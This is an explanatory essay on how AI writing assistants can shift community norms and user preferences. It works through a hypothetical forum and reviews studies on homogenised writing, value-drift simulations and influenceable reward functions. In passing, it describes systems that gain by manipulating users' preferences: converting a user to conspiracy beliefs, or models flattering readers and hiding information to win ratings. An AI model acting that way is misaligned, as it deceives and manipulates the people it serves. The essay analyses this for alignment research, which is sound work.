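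The conflict may also be smaller than it looked. If Dora wants bluntness because she values honesty, the assistant can name the story's main fault clearly in a gentle comment. If she wants to save time, it can keep the comment short. A real conflict remains if she thinks softening a criticism is dishonest, or if the forum's custom forbids mentioning faults. In either case, the assistant should tell her when it has softened something, because the comment will appear under her name.

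Limiting the assistant is much milder than banning blunt comments, because Dora can ignore the assistant and type a blunt comment herself. But if members come to write everything through the assistant, the developer's default would control how people talk on the forum more tightly than any rule the moderators have written.

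## What happens when the system changes the values it learns from?

If the forum's members write nearly everything through the assistant, its drafts become the forum's comments. A developer who later retrains the assistant on those comments will partly be training it on its own output. The members change too. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that values and behaviour shape each other.

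### Two assistants that both look right

In the earlier example, all 100 members write bluntly to match each other, although a gentle forum would be worth 3 to each of them and a blunt one is worth only 2. They would switch to writing gently once the share of gentle comments, $p$, passed 0.4.

One developer trains the assistant on the members' current choices. It drafts bluntly, the members post its drafts, and $p$ stays near 0. A year later he asks the members again how it should draft their comments. All 100 say "blunt", and he concludes that he got it right.

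Another developer has the assistant draft gently for 41 members, who post what it writes. For each of the other 59, 41 of the 99 other writers are now gentle, or just over 41%, so she does better to write gently too. Once those 59 have switched, all 100 members say "gentle", and this developer also concludes that he got it right.

The second developer changed what members prefer to write by changing what they can expect from each other. Neither developer changed how much members value each kind of forum. While the forum is mixed, a comment is worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 2 before. If the remaining members take one round of comments to switch, each member loses about 0.8 in that round and gains 1 in every later round.

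The first developer's assistant could keep the forum blunt, even though he might say he stayed neutral because the forum was blunt when he arrived. Suppose that without the assistant, 50 members would have tried gentle comments one week, after reading an essay on kindness, and that this would have been enough to make the forum gentler. If half of them accept the assistant's blunt drafts instead, only 25 write gently, and they soon give up. The assistant has then prevented a change that nobody opposed. An assistant that copied the current mix of comments would also tend to keep that mix from changing.

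The second developer isn't neutral either, and he was lucky that the members wanted what he chose. If a blunt forum were worth 3 to them and a gentle one 2, the threshold would be 0.6, and gentle drafts for 61 members would move the forum to a practice that everyone considers second best. Even so, the new drafting picks would be unanimous. He should ask members which practice they want before the assistant can affect their answer.

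### Has AI use made people write more alike?

The best field evidence comes from Change.org, a petition website that in 2023 introduced an AI tool for drafting petitions from a short description. The United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and compared the changes in the first three countries with those in Australia.

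They measured the average similarity between petitions from the same country and week on a scale from −1 to 1. Access to the tool raised it by 0.056, or 23% of its earlier average of 0.240. The median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in the titles. Independent raters thought petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but the petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a comment.

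This is good evidence that a shared tool makes texts more alike, but it doesn't show that a norm changed. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions where it was available, using one model and one hidden prompt, so petitions could become more similar even if nobody changed their idea of how a petition should sound. A change in how people write without the tool would be better evidence of a new norm.

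A habit among programmers resembles the forum's loop more closely. Programs that use random numbers often start from an arbitrary "seed", and many programmers choose 42. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that entrants in coding contests converged rapidly on 42 after ChatGPT's release. The model had probably learned the convention from programmers' code, and its suggestions then seem to have strengthened it. The contest entries suggest that AI tools can standardise how people express solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they use.

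Research on prose also supports this. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. The stable content is not very reassuring for the forum, because the norm there is a matter of style, such as whether commenters point out the same fault bluntly or gently.

Not every study finds convergence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students' essays did not become more alike when they were allowed to use AI, even though the share of their text that a detector classified as AI-written rose by 22.2 percentage points, from 6.6% in the control group. The detectable traces disappeared in a second session, when the students wrote without AI, so one exposure apparently left no lasting habit that a detector can find.

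*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and found drops in conceptual diversity that coincided with new versions of the model. The paper treats this as partial support for its theory that feedback between people and AI can entrench false beliefs. However, new versions may also attract users with different tasks, which makes the cause harder to identify.

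*Technohybridism* (2026) summarises experiments in which a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate changed the attitudes people later reported, and in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. It adds that most such studies cover single sessions or limited samples, so they don't connect these effects to a community's norms. None of the work above measured what group members expected from each other before and after AI arrived.

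### A thousand users and their assistants

Researchers lack long-term data, but they can work out what would follow from particular assumptions. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, over 10,000 steps. A random network linked each person to between 1 and 20 others.

A list of 60 numbers, $V$, represents a person's values. The assistant keeps its own estimate of them, $M$. A third list, $E$, represents the values that best suit current conditions, and it drifts slowly or jumps. Forty of the numbers concern the whole society, and the other 20 concern a person's own group. At each step the two lists $V$ and $M$ change as follows:

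$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha(M - V) + s(N - V) + w(E - V) + \text{noise}$$

$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $N$ is the average of the values of the person's neighbours in the network. The weights $\alpha$, $s$ and $w$ set how strongly the assistant, the neighbours and experience of the world influence her, while $\lambda$ sets how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", although they acknowledge it measures influence. They varied these weights and the size of the jumps.

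The assistant learns from the person's past, so it pulls her backwards whenever she changes. If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, she ends up trailing it by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the default settings, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles her lag. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the lag is six times what it would be without an assistant. She may not notice, because the assistant's estimate falls behind along with her values. The gap between the two is only $v/\lambda$, however strongly the assistant influences her, so she goes on trusting it.

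Sudden changes gave a similar result. After a jump of 0.8, the more strongly assistants influenced people, the longer those people took to recover. Recovery slowed sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1. In a shorter run with a jump of 1.5, people whose assistants had a weak influence ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong influence ($\alpha = 0.5$) were still far behind at the end.

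Tomašev and colleagues' proof of stability implies that everyone in the basic model would eventually catch up if conditions stopped changing, so their description of the second group as trapped is an overstatement. With the other weights at their defaults, closing half the gap takes about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 80 when it is 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the jump.

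Groups can also lose their differences. For example, one group's conditions might favour a value of +1 and another's a value of −1. Very strong social ties between them pull both groups towards 0, which suits neither. Values that a developer builds into every assistant can have the same effect even if the groups have no contact. If the built-in value is 0 and influences each group as strongly as experience does, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

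In another version, $E$ itself moves towards the population's average values, as laws and institutions might. People who change slowly then slow the institutions down, which slows the people further. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

The simulation's main assumption is that people's values should match $E$. People do worse the further their values are from it, so an assistant that holds them back is bound to be harmful. But conditions can also change for the worse. If a society began to reward informers, attachment to older values could protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish good drift from harmful drift. They propose weakening the assistant's influence when a user falls behind, but that requires some way of knowing what her values ought to be.

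The basic model also always settles at one resting point when conditions are stable, but the forum has two, all blunt and all gentle. The model therefore can't show a norm tipping at a threshold. It can show how stale personalisation might slow change and which weights matter most, but the weights don't come from measurements of real users.

### Which preferences should judge the change?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, don't assume that one set of values is right. They extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change. Her state of mind at step $t$ is $\theta_t$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action $a_t$ affects both the world $s_t$ and her state of mind, with probability

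$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A person scores each step with the reward function $R_{\theta_t}$, so the same step can get different scores depending on her state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best under every reward function she could come to have.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects to the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing +100. Three showings total +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Judging everything by his original preferences would prevent this, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one when he started using the system.

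In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, no matter how miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a cost in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
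| Hers at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | She may be unable to change her mind, or end up like Derek |
| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Hers at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers at the next step only | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
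| Those of one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may find the system worse than its absence | Often only inaction qualifies |

They compare ordinary RLHF to the second objective because people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information. Planning over a shorter period removes some slow forms of manipulation, but it leaves out long-term harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes.

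The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. If the example involved a language course that Bob dreaded until he took it, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would want the system to encourage him to take it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a group whose combined preferences change. On the forum, the ambiguity depends on whether the reward functions rate drafts or the forum itself. Members of a blunt forum prefer blunt drafts and members of a gentle one prefer gentle drafts, so no drafting policy is best according to both. But members rate the gentle forum higher whichever forum they are in, so the second developer's change passes even the last test in the table once its benefits have made up for the losses during the transition.

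The change passes only if members' ratings are stable. If years of bluntness could turn a member against the gentle forum, as in the earlier discussion of adaptive preferences, the last objective would let that possible future self veto the change. Because this objective protects everyone a member might become, it can block a change that every current member wants.

### Putting limits on influence

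Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work but regard the last objective as too cautious. They argue that systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, lasting commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve her well-being within five constraints:

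- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she regrets the outcome when she looks back.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast her preferences move.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that the factual errors behind her preferences don't grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* keeps more options open when the system is less sure what she wants.

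For bounded influence, let $\bar\theta_t$ be her expected preferences at step $t$ with the system, and $\bar\theta^0_t$ her expected preferences under some baseline. If $d$ measures the distance between them, the total over the whole period must stay within a budget $B$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(\bar\theta_t, \bar\theta^0_t) \leq B$$

A second limit applies to the distance at each step.

The constraints work better together than separately. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because it relies on his final preferences, and as a conspiracy theorist he approves of what happened. Epistemic integrity would protect him, because he now has more false beliefs. It helps less on the forum, where people can prefer one tone to the other without being wrong about any facts.

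Whether the second developer stays within the influence budget depends on what he counts as a preference. He has reversed the preferences of all 100 members if he counts the drafts they pick, but has changed none if he counts the practice they want. The layers are useful here because they at least let him record both.

The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor for education, but leave the choice open. If the forum would have stayed blunt without an assistant, the developer who drafts gently is exerting influence. But if 50 members would have tried gentle comments and tipped the forum toward them, the developer who drafts bluntly is exerting influence instead.

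Inner coherence has a similar gap. A member who writes bluntly but values gentleness has a conflict between layers. The assistant could reduce it by helping the forum change or by gradually persuading her to stop caring about gentleness. Both would make her more coherent, and she might endorse either afterwards. The influence budget could rule out the persuasion, but only if somebody sets $B$ low enough.

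The framework still requires someone to decide which changes count as improvements, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment is underdetermined until someone does. They also accept that comparing a system against no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, because preserving those preferences may itself be harmful.

Their framework does make a developer state his choices publicly, so others can dispute them. On the forum, he could ask members which practice they want before he launches the assistant, publish the result with his baseline and limits, and ask them again every few months. If their answer changed, he would have to consider whether they had learned something or whether his assistant had worn them down.
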